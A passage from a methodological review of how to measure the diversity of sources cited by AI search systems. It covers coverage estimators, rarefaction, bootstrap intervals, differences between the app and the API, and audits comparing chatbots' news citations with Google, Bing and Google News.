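Suppose one system spreads its citations evenly over 5 outlets and another over 500. The second is 100 times as diverse by any Hill number. The table shows the expected number of distinct outlets in samples of different sizes.

| Citations sampled | Narrow system | Broad system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 91 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 432 | 86 |

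A sample of 100 citations includes every outlet the narrow system cites but misses more than 400 of the broad system's outlets. Equal samples therefore make the two systems look more alike than they are. For this reason, Wright and colleagues warn against comparing language models by sending each the same number of prompts.

Hill numbers of higher order usually suffer less, because they depend mainly on common categories, which turn up early. At order 2, the Simpson index even has a simple correction. If x is the number of citations an outlet receives in a sample of n, replace the sum of squared shares with

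Σ x(x − 1) / (n(n − 1))

This version never pairs a citation with itself, and its average over many samples is correct at any sample size. For ten citations to ten different outlets, it gives an HHI of 0, whereas the usual formula gives 1,000. Richness has no similar correction, because a sample contains no direct evidence of the outlets it missed.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

Sample coverage is the share of a system's whole output that belongs to categories already seen in the sample. If the outlets in a sample receive 70% of all the citations the system would ever produce, coverage is 70%. We can estimate coverage from the sample alone, using a formula that Good (1953) published and credited to Alan Turing.

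If a sample of 100 citations has 30 "singletons", or outlets that appear exactly once, we can treat each citation in turn as a new one and check whether its outlet appears among the other 99. For 30 of the citations it doesn't, so we can estimate that about 30% of the system's citations go to outlets missing from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the system's citations that go to outlets in the sample, is 1 − f1/n, where f1 is the number of singletons and n is the number of citations sampled. Here it is 70%.

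This is slightly too low, because each check used only 99 citations. The 100th citation goes to a new outlet with a probability of about f1/n. When it does, that outlet's whole share moves from unseen to seen. To correct for this, we need the typical share of an outlet that appears once.

We can find it by the same trick. A removed citation belongs to an outlet that appears once among the other 99 only if that outlet appears twice in the full sample. If there are 10 such "doubletons", they account for 20 citations. So outlets that appear once should receive about 20% of all citations between them. Divided among 30 outlets, that is about 0.67% each, rather than the 1% each has in the sample. Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, give a refined formula for this share, 2f2 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2), where f2 is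 the number of doubletons. Reducing f1/n by that proportion gives the estimator that Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use:

Coverage = 1 − (f1/n) · [(n − 1)f1 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2)]

| Citations (n) | Singletons (f1) | Doubletons (f2) | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1 − 0.30 × 2,970/2,990 | 70.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 1 − 0.05 × 495/505 | 95.1% |

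Both samples contain 100 citations, but the next citation has about a 30% chance of going to a new outlet in the first and a 5% chance in the second.

High coverage doesn't mean the sample contains most of the categories. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* gives the example of a community in which three species make up 95% of individuals and 100 others make up 0.05% each. A sample containing only the three common species has 95% coverage but has missed 100 of the 103 species. This matters to anyone worried about small outlets disappearing, because a sample of answers with high coverage could still miss most of them.

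The estimate is also sensitive to errors that create false singletons. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao found that misread DNA creates them in studies of microbes, making the microbes look more diverse than they are. Invented web addresses have the same effect on a citation count, as do paraphrases that the software fails to merge with the original claim.

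Citations in one answer aren't independent draws, either. Three links to a site in a single answer make it look well sampled, even if it never appears again. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) gives a version of the estimator for ecological surveys that record only which species each trap contains. We can treat each answer as a trap and count a domain once per answer. Suppose 50 answers contain 200 domain appearances counted this way, with 40 domains found in only one answer and 15 in exactly two. Estimated coverage is 1 − (40/200) × [49 × 40 / (49 × 40 + 2 × 15)], or about 80%.

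### Rarefaction to equal coverage

Rarefaction means shrinking the larger sample, on paper, until it is comparable with the smaller one. The analyst calculates what an average random subsample would contain. Ecologists long used subsamples of equal size, but many now use subsamples of equal coverage. Chao and Jost's data on beetles from two forest sites show how much this matters. (The last two rows are calculated from their species counts.)

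| | Second-growth forest | Old-growth forest |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles collected | 976 | 237 |
| Species found | 140 | 112 |
| Singletons, doubletons | 70, 17 | 84, 10 |
| Estimated coverage | 93% | 65% |
| Species at equal size (237 beetles) | 70 | 112 |
| Species at equal coverage (65%) | 31 | 112 |

In samples of equal size, the old-growth forest has 1.6 times as many beetle species as the second-growth forest, although the raw counts make the second-growth forest look richer. At equal coverage, which takes only about 55 of the second-growth beetles, the old-growth forest has 3.6 times as many species.

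Comparing samples at equal coverage gives the right ratio for the two systems in the earlier example. When outlets are equally common, a sample with 80% coverage contains 80% of them, or 4 outlets for the narrow system and 400 for the broad one. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) recommend equal-coverage samples as more robust, and Wright and colleagues use them to compare models in their study of 70 million claims.

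*On species richness and rarefaction* argues that rarefaction to equal sample size and rarefaction to equal coverage measure different things, and equal size is sometimes the right choice. Someone who wants to know how many outlets a user will see in the next 100 answers should compare 100 answers from each system. Equal coverage is better for comparing the systems themselves. But if the least complete sample has only 65% coverage, the comparison reveals little about the rarest third of the output.

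Planning for coverage is better than repairing the sample later. Researchers can choose a target, such as 90%, and collect answers from each system until they reach it. If the budget runs out first, they can use the formulas in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* to predict what a larger sample would contain. For richness, these predictions are reliable only up to about twice the original sample size.

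### How wide is the margin of error?

Two samples with the same coverage can still differ by chance. To estimate by how much, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw answers at random from the ones collected, putting each back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. They then recalculate the score, repeat the process perhaps a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

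Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, calculated bootstrap intervals for how often OpenAI's SearchGPT cited different sites. In answers to 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of the citations (interval about 5.5% to 12.5%) and *Runner's World* had 6.0% (about 4.0% to 8.0%). Sielinski concludes that the sample can't show which site leads. That may be right, but the overlap between the intervals doesn't prove it, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap somewhat. A better test is to calculate the gap between the two sites in every bootstrap sample and check whether the resulting interval includes zero.

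The ordinary bootstrap underestimates richness because each resample leaves out any given item with a probability of about 37% and cannot contain an outlet that the original sample missed. If a sample has 30 outlets that each appear only once, a resample loses about 11 of them. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* therefore adds an estimated number of unseen species (here, outlets) before resampling.

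Resampling answers to ten fixed questions shows only how the score might vary if researchers asked those ten again. To generalise to a wider set of questions, they have to resample the questions, as Wright and colleagues do with their 155 topics.

### Asking the same question again

*Don't Measure Once* measured how much AI search systems vary when asked the same question repeatedly. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity 32 German-language consumer questions up to ten times each, and compared answers collected within 24 hours of each other. They used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number that appear in either.

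Answers from the same day overlapped by 32% to 43% on average, depending on the subject. Answers from consecutive days overlapped by 34% to 42%, so most of the day-to-day change is probably the same randomness found within a day. Average same-day overlap ranged from 23% for ChatGPT to 51% for Gemini. Some questions averaged below 20% and others above 80%.

Jaccard figures can make answers seem more different than they are. If two answers cite six sources each and share three, they cite nine distinct sources between them, so their overlap is 33%, even though half of each answer's sources appear in the other. Still, a user who asks twice will often see different sources, and researchers who ask only once can't tell whether the model cites a source consistently or cited it by chance.

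*Don't Measure Once* recommends at least eight runs per question for tracking sources. With that many runs, a typical estimate of how often a source appears has a standard error below 10 percentage points, which is still a wide margin. The recommendation is also meant for marketers following particular sites, so it doesn't carry over directly to diversity scores.

For a fixed number of answers, asking new questions gives a more precise estimate of a system's average per-answer score than repeating the same questions. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between questions and also 0.2 between runs of the same question. The average then has a standard error of 0.066 with ten questions asked ten times each, and 0.028 with a hundred questions asked once. Repeats are still needed to separate the two kinds of variation, or to measure the pooled diversity of answers to a single question.

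### The app and the programming interface

Most people use an assistant through a website or an app, but researchers mostly prefer the application programming interface (API), which lets their software send thousands of questions automatically. Companies may use different instructions, search settings and safeguards for the two, even when the model has the same name.

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compared the sources that ChatGPT's website and API gave in response to requests for news. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers about German-speaking countries over five weeks. Welt.de and bild.de made up about 13% of references on the website and 2% in the API. Both belong to Axel Springer, a publisher that has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Public broadcasters made up 34.6% of the sources on the website and 12.2% in the API, which drew more on encyclopedias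 and little-known sites.

The licence could explain the Springer figures, but so could the website's general tendency to favour popular outlets, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It does show that an audit of the API would have missed most of the Springer citations that users saw.

A simple count can hide such a difference. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 three times each through ChatGPT and three times through the API, with web search on. Answers cited an average of 3.2 domains either way, but they were often different domains:

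| Average overlap between answers to the same question | Domains | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Same route | 39% | 17–18% |
| One through ChatGPT, one through the API | 29.8% | 10.9% |

Most of the disagreement between the two routes comes from ordinary variation between runs. Without the same-route figures as a baseline, an overlap of 29.8% would make the routes look very different.

Copying the app's settings into the API may not make the two give the same results. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the app and the API within seconds of each other. They used fresh browser sessions, with memory off and web search turned off or discouraged. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Changing the system prompt, the sampling settings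 and the amount of reasoning altered some results but didn't reliably close the gap. The tests measured accuracy, bias and flattery rather than sources, so they show only that the app and the API differ even without search.

Researchers also cannot measure the gap between API and web answers once and correct for it afterwards, because it changes. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same through the API (74.8) and the web interface (71.7). Within three months the web score fell to nearly zero, while the API score stayed at about 75. Some other models scored higher through the API, and others scored higher through the web interface. A study of what users see should therefore collect its answers from the product they use, even though this is slower.

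### Whose questions, and from where?

A sample of answers can represent only the kinds of questions that produced it. *Don't Measure Once* took its questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes, Pu and colleagues used messages that patients had sent to an online medical service, and Sielinski had ChatGPT write his. Sielinski acknowledges that a model may associate topics with particular sources, which could influence the queries it writes. When ChatGPT produced the same query twice, he kept both, reasoning that popular questions recur in real life too. Keeping duplicates is reasonable for estimating what users typically see, but nobody knows whether ChatGPT repeats questions in the same proportions as people do.

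Wording matters partly because it can determine whether the system searches. In *Don't Measure Once*, ChatGPT tended not to search when asked for definitions. The media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia examines in *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, 2026) whether people put political questions to chatbots as keywords or full sentences, and how often these questions trigger a search. Such evidence would be a better basis for auditors' wording than their own habits.

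Systems may also tailor sources to a user's language and location. *Don't Measure Once* used servers in Switzerland, so its results may not hold elsewhere. A study of language or location should vary the two separately to show which one caused a difference. Collection dates matter especially for news, because one big story can fill a week's answers with the same agency reports. In the German news study, diversity scores rose and fell from week to week.

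Testing with fresh accounts that have no memory makes results easier to reproduce, but many users have long histories with their assistant. Pu and colleagues expect memory features to widen the gap between what audits find and what users see.

### Rules to fix in advance

As with the choice of categories, researchers should decide how to count before they see the results, or they may drift towards the rules that give the most striking finding.

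ChatGPT cited nothing in 57.8% of the same-day runs in *Don't Measure Once*. If 58 of 100 answers have no citations and the other 42 cite five domains each, the average is 2.1 domains per answer with the empty answers included and 5 without them. *Don't Measure Once* excluded empty answers from its same-day comparison of sources because a pair with one empty answer would have counted as zero overlap. The clearest solution is to report the share of empty answers separately from the diversity of the rest.

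Cited pages are the right choice for studying what readers see, and retrieved pages for studying what the search stage returns to the model. A study shouldn't use cited pages for some systems and retrieved pages for others just because their logs differ.

Sielinski distinguishes a domain's citation share, the percentage of all citations that go to it, from its prevalence, the percentage of answers that cite it at all. If ten answers contain 50 citations, and one answer links to a site ten times while the others never cite it, the site has a 20% share but a prevalence of 10%.

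Counting pages makes systems look more varied and less stable than counting domains, as the overlap figures from Pu and colleagues show. Domains are the easiest unit to apply consistently. Brands are better for studying what readers recognise, and owners are better for studying media power. Counting brands or owners requires a list that assigns each domain to a brand or company, which the researchers should publish.

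Some addresses in citation data are not real sources. *Don't Measure Once* found images.openai.com 889 times in one set of ChatGPT data, or 5.8% of the citations. The researchers removed it because it is a server that delivers pictures. Researchers also need a rule for invented addresses, such as news-site1.com, which The Decoder mentions. A simple count would treat it as another outlet.

### What a study should report

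Two scores are comparable only if readers can check that the researchers produced them in the same way. A study should report:

- the full list of questions, where they came from, their language, and the number of runs of each
- the product and model version, app or API, search and memory settings, location and dates
- the share of answers without citations, and how the score treats them
- whether it counts retrieved or cited pages, and how it handles repeated links
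- the unit, any list of brands or owners, and the addresses removed
- the exact formula, including the order q and the source of any similarities, and whether the score is per-answer or pooled
- the estimated coverage of each sample, and the size or coverage at which it compares the systems
- an interval for each score, and whether the bootstrap resampled questions or answers

Publishing the answers themselves, with their links, is better still, because other researchers can then recalculate the score under their own rules.

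## Do AI search systems draw on fewer sources than search engines?

A single AI search answer usually draws on fewer sources than a page of search results. AI search systems cite three or four websites on average, while the first page of a search engine lists about ten links. The comparison is harder over thousands of answers, because an assistant that cites three sites at a time could cite different ones each time. One large audit reports that AI search is more diverse than Google and Bing, while several others report that it is less diverse. The better evidence suggests that AI search draws on fewer outlets for news in English, but the audits don't settle the question for the web as a whole.

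### Fewer sources in each answer

The largest comparison is *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. Nearly a quarter of the queries were keywords trending in the United States in July and August 2025. Most of the rest were related questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. The researchers used a browser, as an ordinary user would, and counted only the sources displayed, which for Google and Bing meant those on the first page of results.

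The AI answers contained an average of 4.3 links to 3.4 domains. The search engines' pages contained 10.3 links to 7.3 domains.

Part of the gap comes from answers that cite no sources, which made up 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's. Grok's 62,420 links therefore came from about 10,000 answers, or roughly six links each. Its average is low mostly because it seldom cites anything, not because it gives unusually few links when it does.

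*Answer Bubbles* found a similar gap with 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. GPT-4o mini with web search cited a median of three sources, while Google's ordinary results page almost always had nine or ten. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, averaged seven references. But Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the questions, and the share ranged from 84% for business to 32% for travel and technology. The ordinary results still appear below an overview, so its references add to those links.

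These figures count the sources each system shows. A person who opens one of ten search results has read one source, while an AI answer may combine three, so a shorter list doesn't prove that the reader learns from fewer sources.

### A bigger pool of websites?

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI search cites a more diverse set of domains than search engines do, partly because 37% of the 124,287 domains in the data appeared only in AI answers. Another 38% appeared in both AI answers and search engine results, and the remaining 25% appeared only in search engine results. In total, the AI systems cited about 93,000 different domains, and the search engines listed about 78,000.

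But this compares six AI systems with two search engines. Adding systems to a pool almost always adds domains, even if each system draws on a narrow range of them. A fairer test would compare one AI system with one search engine, or compare the two search engines with the average over every pair of AI systems.

The other reason is the Gini coefficient, which was lower for all six AI systems than for either search engine, so the AI systems' citations looked more evenly spread. But the Gini tends to be too low in small samples, as it was for assistant B.

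### Do fewer citations explain the low Gini scores?

The table sorts the six systems by total number of cited links. Zhang and colleagues tested each gap in the Gini coefficient by resampling the queries 1,000 times. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

| AI search system | Links cited | p-value against Bing | p-value against Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 62,420 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
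| Gemini | 182,541 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| ChatGPT | 206,590 | 0.103 | 0.026 |
| Perplexity | 280,699 | 0.759 | 0.672 |
| Google AI Mode | 414,524 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Copilot Search | 1,029,015 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Only the two systems with the fewest links clearly differ from both search engines. ChatGPT, which has the third fewest, differs from Google alone, and that result would not survive a correction for making twelve comparisons. The other three are indistinguishable from the search engines. (Copilot's total works out at 18 links per query, so it probably includes repeated links.)

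We would expect this pattern if small samples were lowering the scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation for Gemini and Grok. The tiny p-values don't count against it, because every resample of Grok's answers has about as few links as the original and so repeats the bias.

But shorter answers can also raise the Gini, depending on which links the AI system drops, so the pattern isn't proof. Suppose a search engine lists Wikipedia and nine other sites for each of 100 queries, and the other 900 listings are spread evenly over 100 sites. Its Gini is 0.09. If an AI system keeps Wikipedia and only two of the other sites for each query, again spread evenly, its Gini is 0.32, because Wikipedia now has a third of all citations.

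Anyone with the data could easily test this directly by drawing 62,420 of Google's listings at random, recalculating the Gini coefficient, and checking whether Grok's is still lower. Until someone does that, the low scores of Grok and Gemini are weak evidence of diversity, and the other four systems' scores provide almost none.

A system can have a low Gini coefficient and still rely heavily on one site. Wikipedia received 41% of Gemini's citations to domains that had a credibility rating.

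### Different websites, whatever their number

The audits agree more closely that AI systems choose different sites from search engines. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the average ChatGPT answer included only 12% of the domains on Google's first page for the same query, and the average Perplexity answer included 41%. But an answer with 3.4 domains, the average, can include at most about 47% of the domains on a page with 7.3, so Perplexity's 41% is fairly close to the maximum.

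*Answer Bubbles* avoids this limit by comparing each system's 100 most-cited domains across all questions. The Jaccard overlap with Google's ordinary results was 25% for GPT-4o mini and 68% for AI Overviews, which corresponds to about 40 and 81 shared domains out of 100.

The kinds of site differ too:

| Share of citations | GPT-4o mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Google's ordinary results |
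|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News and media | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o mini almost never cited forums where ordinary people describe their experiences. Whether that is a loss depends on the question, because a forum is a poor source for a drug dose but may be the best one for what a treatment feels like.

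Gemini and Copilot linked to more obscure sites than Google or Bing did, while ChatGPT's sites were about as popular as Google's. Zhang and colleagues looked up each domain in a ranking of websites by traffic, which covered about half of the domains. The median rank was 713th for ChatGPT, 746th for Google, 2,412th for Bing, around 3,800th for Gemini and around 3,900th for Copilot.

### As many results, but fewer news outlets

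For news, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing samples of equal size in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every evening for seven days in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs, and collected the top ten results from Google News at the same time.

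| System | Results | Outlets over all topics | Average outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |

GPT-4o mini returned almost exactly as many results as Google News but from fewer than half as many outlets, so sample size can't explain the difference. Minici and colleagues also adjusted the counts per topic for the number of results, and their findings didn't change.

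Gemini's ranking depends on whether outlets are counted per topic or across all topics. Of the three models, it returned the most outlets per topic but the fewest overall, and the difference between its per-topic count and that of Google News was not statistically significant. Its overall count was low because it returned the same outlets for many topics. Its average outlet appeared in about three of the 24 topics, compared with two for the other models and 1.6 for Google News. Someone who followed all 24 topics would therefore see the same outlets repeatedly, even though Gemini's results for any one topic were fairly varied.

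The Gini coefficients gave weaker evidence of a difference than the outlet counts did. Only GPT-4o mini was significantly more unequal than Google News, although the audit's summary describes AI models in general as more unequal.

Two checks make the results more convincing. The researchers repeated the audit with 16 descriptions of the reader, varying age, sex, wealth and politics, and found no significant change. They also asked GPT-4o mini about ten of the topics ten times each. The median overlap between the lists of links was 80%, compared with the 23% that *Don't Measure Once* found for the sources in ChatGPT's answers on the same day. Requesting ten recent articles through the API apparently produces much more stable sources than asking an ordinary question in the app. It is also less typical of how people use an assistant, so the audit provides only limited evidence about everyday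 answers.

### Counting outlets by how much answers overlap

Kerche and colleagues use an index that solves the problem of unequal answer lengths differently. Their audit, published in November 2026, covers 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries. They turned each event into a question and put it to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models, asking from both the country concerned and the United States, in both English and the local language. They kept only the news outlets among the sources.

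To calculate the index, pick two answers from the same system at random, and then pick one outlet at random from each. The concentration C is the probability that the two outlets are the same:

C = average over all pairs of answers of |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

Sᵢ is the set of outlets in answer i, and the numerator is the number of outlets that the two answers share. The effective number of outlets is 1/C.

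Suppose one answer uses *O Globo* and Reuters, a second uses *O Globo* and *Folha*, and a third uses *O Globo* and Reuters again. The first and second share one outlet, so their fraction is 1/(2 × 2), or 0.25. The second and third also give 0.25, and the first and third, which share both outlets, give 0.5. The average is one third, so the effective number is 3.

The index resembles a Hill number of order 2, but it only compares different answers with each other, so the length of the answers doesn't bias it. A system that picks two outlets at random from a pool of 100 for each answer scores about 100, as does one that picks ten. The index is therefore good at detecting whether a system keeps returning to the same outlets, but it doesn't measure how many sources a single reader gets.

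The next table gives scores for people searching from their own country in the local language ("local") and from the United States in English ("foreign"). The first two columns compare answers about the same country, and the last two compare answers across all countries for which a system was available.

| System | Local, within a country | Foreign, within a country | Local, across countries | Foreign, across countries |
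|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 124.0 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | 156.2 | 132.5 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | 142.5 | 127.5 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 147.5 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | 127.6 | 48.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | 46.9 | 118.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | 33.9 | 13.7 |

Within a country, every model scored below every search engine for questions in English, whether the questions came from the United States or from that country. Across countries, every model except Perplexity also scored below every search engine, and Perplexity's score was close to theirs. GPT-4o mini's answers to foreign users overlapped as much as they would if it had drawn all its news about nine countries from about 14 outlets.

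In local languages, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity still scored below all three search engines, but Claude and Grok scored higher than Google for local users. This was mainly because Google fell from 79.9 effective outlets in English to 24.3, while the models' diversity within a country was not much higher than in English. Much of the gap in English therefore comes from the search engines, which find a much wider range of outlets for English questions than for questions in local languages.

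GPT-4o mini's very low scores may partly reflect how its sources were counted. Kerche and colleagues counted every page the other models retrieved, but for GPT-4o mini they could count only the pages it cited. If it retrieves less familiar outlets but doesn't cite them, its scores would be too low compared with the others.

The models gave local users a smaller share of domestic news outlets than the search engines did. An average of 41.3% of the outlets that the search engines returned to these users were domestic, and the models' share was lower by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity). The domestic share needs to be measured separately from the number of outlets because a system can rank high on one and low on the other. Grok's local users got a higher effective number of outlets than Google's, but their domestic share was 9.5 points below the search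 engines' average.

This shortfall was consistent only for local users. For tourists writing in English inside the country, GPT-4o mini's share of domestic news was 5.9 points higher than the average search engine's, and Grok's was 7.6 points lower. Google had the lowest domestic share of the three search engines, and GPT-4o mini's shortfall for local users was not significant when compared with Google alone.

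### One brand with a third of the citations

A small British study produced the most quoted figure on this subject. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews on 100 news questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, in October and November 2025. The think tank analysed more than 2,500 links. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, one brand received an average of 34% of each tool's links to journalism:

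| Tool | Most-cited news brand | Share of news links | Smallest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 1,681 |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 37% | 1,369 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 961 |
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 27% | 729 |

The last column squares each share to give the minimum Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the value if every other outlet's share were negligible. ChatGPT's minimum of 729 is compatible with the value of about 800 for OpenAI's models in Yang's data.

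No source had 34% of the total, although the summary of the IPPR report describes that figure as the share of "the single most-cited news source". Two brands led in different tools, and the BBC didn't appear in ChatGPT or Gemini. If the four tools had each produced the same number of news links, the BBC's share of all the links would be 18%. The 34% figure is still the relevant one for somebody who uses only one tool.

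The BBC's absence from ChatGPT's news sources also shows that a concentration score can reflect publishers' choices. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, and OpenAI said in response to the study that it respects such decisions, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block.

Licensing may also matter, since the *Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with such deals and found that GPT-4o mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its results than the other systems did. This could be favouritism, or it could be because outlets without a deal are more likely to block OpenAI, which would leave a larger share of the results to its partners.

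### How much more concentrated than in 2017?

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen provides a baseline for the IPPR figures. He calculated each AI tool's HHI from the shares of its ten most-cited brands and compared the results with UK figures from 2017, most of which came from software that tracked people's browsing. The AI tools were far more concentrated than search, social media or news aggregators had been. They were also more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, the most concentrated route to online news at the time.

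The ten shares add up to less than 100% if a tool cited more than ten brands, as these tools almost certainly did. This hardly affects the HHI. If the top ten brands have 80% of the links and the tenth has 2%, the missing brands share the other 20% and have at most 2% each, so together they can add at most 20 × 2, or 40 points. Leaving them out makes the tools look slightly less concentrated than they are, which works against Nielsen's conclusion.

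Other ways of calculating the HHI would distort it more. Rescaling the ten shares to add up to 100% would multiply it by 1/0.8², or 1.56. Squaring the percentage of answers that cite each outlet, which IPPR's press release *Revealed* (2026) gives, would also inflate it, because one answer can cite several outlets and these percentages can add up to far more than 100%. The *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, which would add 58², or 3,364, to the HHI, whereas its 27% share of the links adds only 729.

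The published link shares also give a rough upper limit on the HHI. The leading brand had about four times as many links as the runner-up on average, so a typical tool had one brand with 34% and no other with more than about 8.5%. Its HHI can't be higher than about 1,720 (34² + 66 × 8.5). Nielsen writes that results for France are "also about the 2,000 bar" for a highly concentrated market, which implies similar values for the UK, but the link shares suggest that a typical tool was somewhat below 2,000.

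A more serious problem is that the two datasets record different things, as Nielsen acknowledges. The 2017 data cover visits by people who chose what to read, so someone who opened the BBC's site every morning added to its share each time. The AI data cover links in answers to 100 machine-written questions. The news market has also changed since 2017. Putting the same 100 questions to a search engine would have given a much better baseline with little extra work.

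Nielsen's comparison fits the older finding that search spreads attention more widely than direct visits to news sites do. *Concentration of online news traffic* (Fletcher, 2022) found that direct traffic to UK news sites was highly concentrated, while traffic from search engines, social media and aggregators was less so. If people replace searches with AI answers, some of that spreading effect could disappear, though showing this would require browsing data from AI users.

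### Why the audits disagree

The audits count different things, compare them with different baselines and add them up in different ways. When they measure the same quantity, their results rarely conflict.

| Audit | Unit | Baseline | Level and measure | Result for AI search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All domains on display | Google and Bing, first page | Per answer, plain count | Fewer |
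| Zhang and colleagues | All domains on display | Google and Bing, first page | Pooled, Gini | Lower, clearly so for two of six systems |
| *Answer Bubbles* | All sources on display | Google, first page | Per answer, plain count | Fewer |
| Minici and colleagues | Domains in a list of news articles | Google News | Pooled by topic, plain count | Fewer, significantly so for two of three models |
| Kerche and colleagues | News outlets, mostly retrieved | Google, Bing and Yahoo | Pooled, effective number from overlap | Fewer in English, mixed in local languages |
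| Nielsen | News brands cited in the text | UK news use in 2017 | Pooled, HHI | More concentrated |

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. For local users asking about one country, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 29.2 effective outlets, compared with 24.3 for Google and 53.6 for Bing. Claude would therefore appear to widen the range of news if Google were the only baseline, and to narrow it if Bing were. Google News is also a demanding baseline because it exists to collect reports from many publishers.

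The choice of measure can also change which system seems to depend more on a source. In *Answer Bubbles*, Wikipedia appeared in 81% of Google's ordinary results pages and in 49% of GPT-4o mini's answers, so Google seems to depend on it more. But a results page has nine or ten links, and GPT-4o mini's answers typically had three. If Wikipedia appeared only once in each of those pages and answers, it had about 8.5% of Google's links and about 16% of GPT-4o mini's, so GPT-4o mini depends on it more by share of citations.

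The evidence that AI search uses fewer outlets is strongest where methodological choices affect the result least. GPT-4o mini used fewer than half as many outlets as Google News when both returned the same number of results. In Latin America, every model used fewer outlets than every search engine it was compared with for English questions about a single country. Both findings are about news, and no audit has made an equally careful comparison for medical questions, shopping or the rest of the web.

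### The models tested, and the ones people use

Most of the systems in these audits are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-5 Instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The Claude model that Kerche and colleagues audited was 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024. Newer models may search more often or read more pages before they answer, and either change could alter every figure above. More recently, Bridgman and Owen (2026) examined in *AI News Audit* how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok use and distribute Canadian journalism.

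Much of the evidence that AI narrows the news comes from GPT-4o mini, so generalizing from it to other AI products requires particular caution. The model appears in three of the audits, and had the lowest outlet count per topic in one and the lowest effective numbers in another. It was small and cheap even when it was new, and researchers used it through a programming interface rather than the ChatGPT app.

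*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that Google accounted for 92% of AI search traffic in August 2025, while ChatGPT, Perplexity and five other assistants shared the remaining 8%. Google's AI products were among the closest to ordinary search in these audits. AI Overviews shared about 81 of their top 100 domains with Google's ordinary results, and the Gini coefficient of AI Mode was indistinguishable from that of either search engine. For most users, the change in sources was therefore probably smaller in 2025 than audits of chatbots suggest. News may be an exception, since AI Overviews had the highest share for a single brand in the IPPR study, although that figure comes from only 61 overviews.

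## Are the claims in model answers becoming more or less diverse?

Between 2023 and 2025, the range of claims about a given topic widened in most families of language models, though it was still narrower than that of the pages a web search finds. But when a request has many valid answers, several newer models produce a smaller range of them than older models did. Both can be true because a model can write about a subject in more detail while writing about the same subject every time.

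The evidence that claims in model answers are becoming more diverse comes mainly from *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), another version of *What and Whose Knowledge?*.

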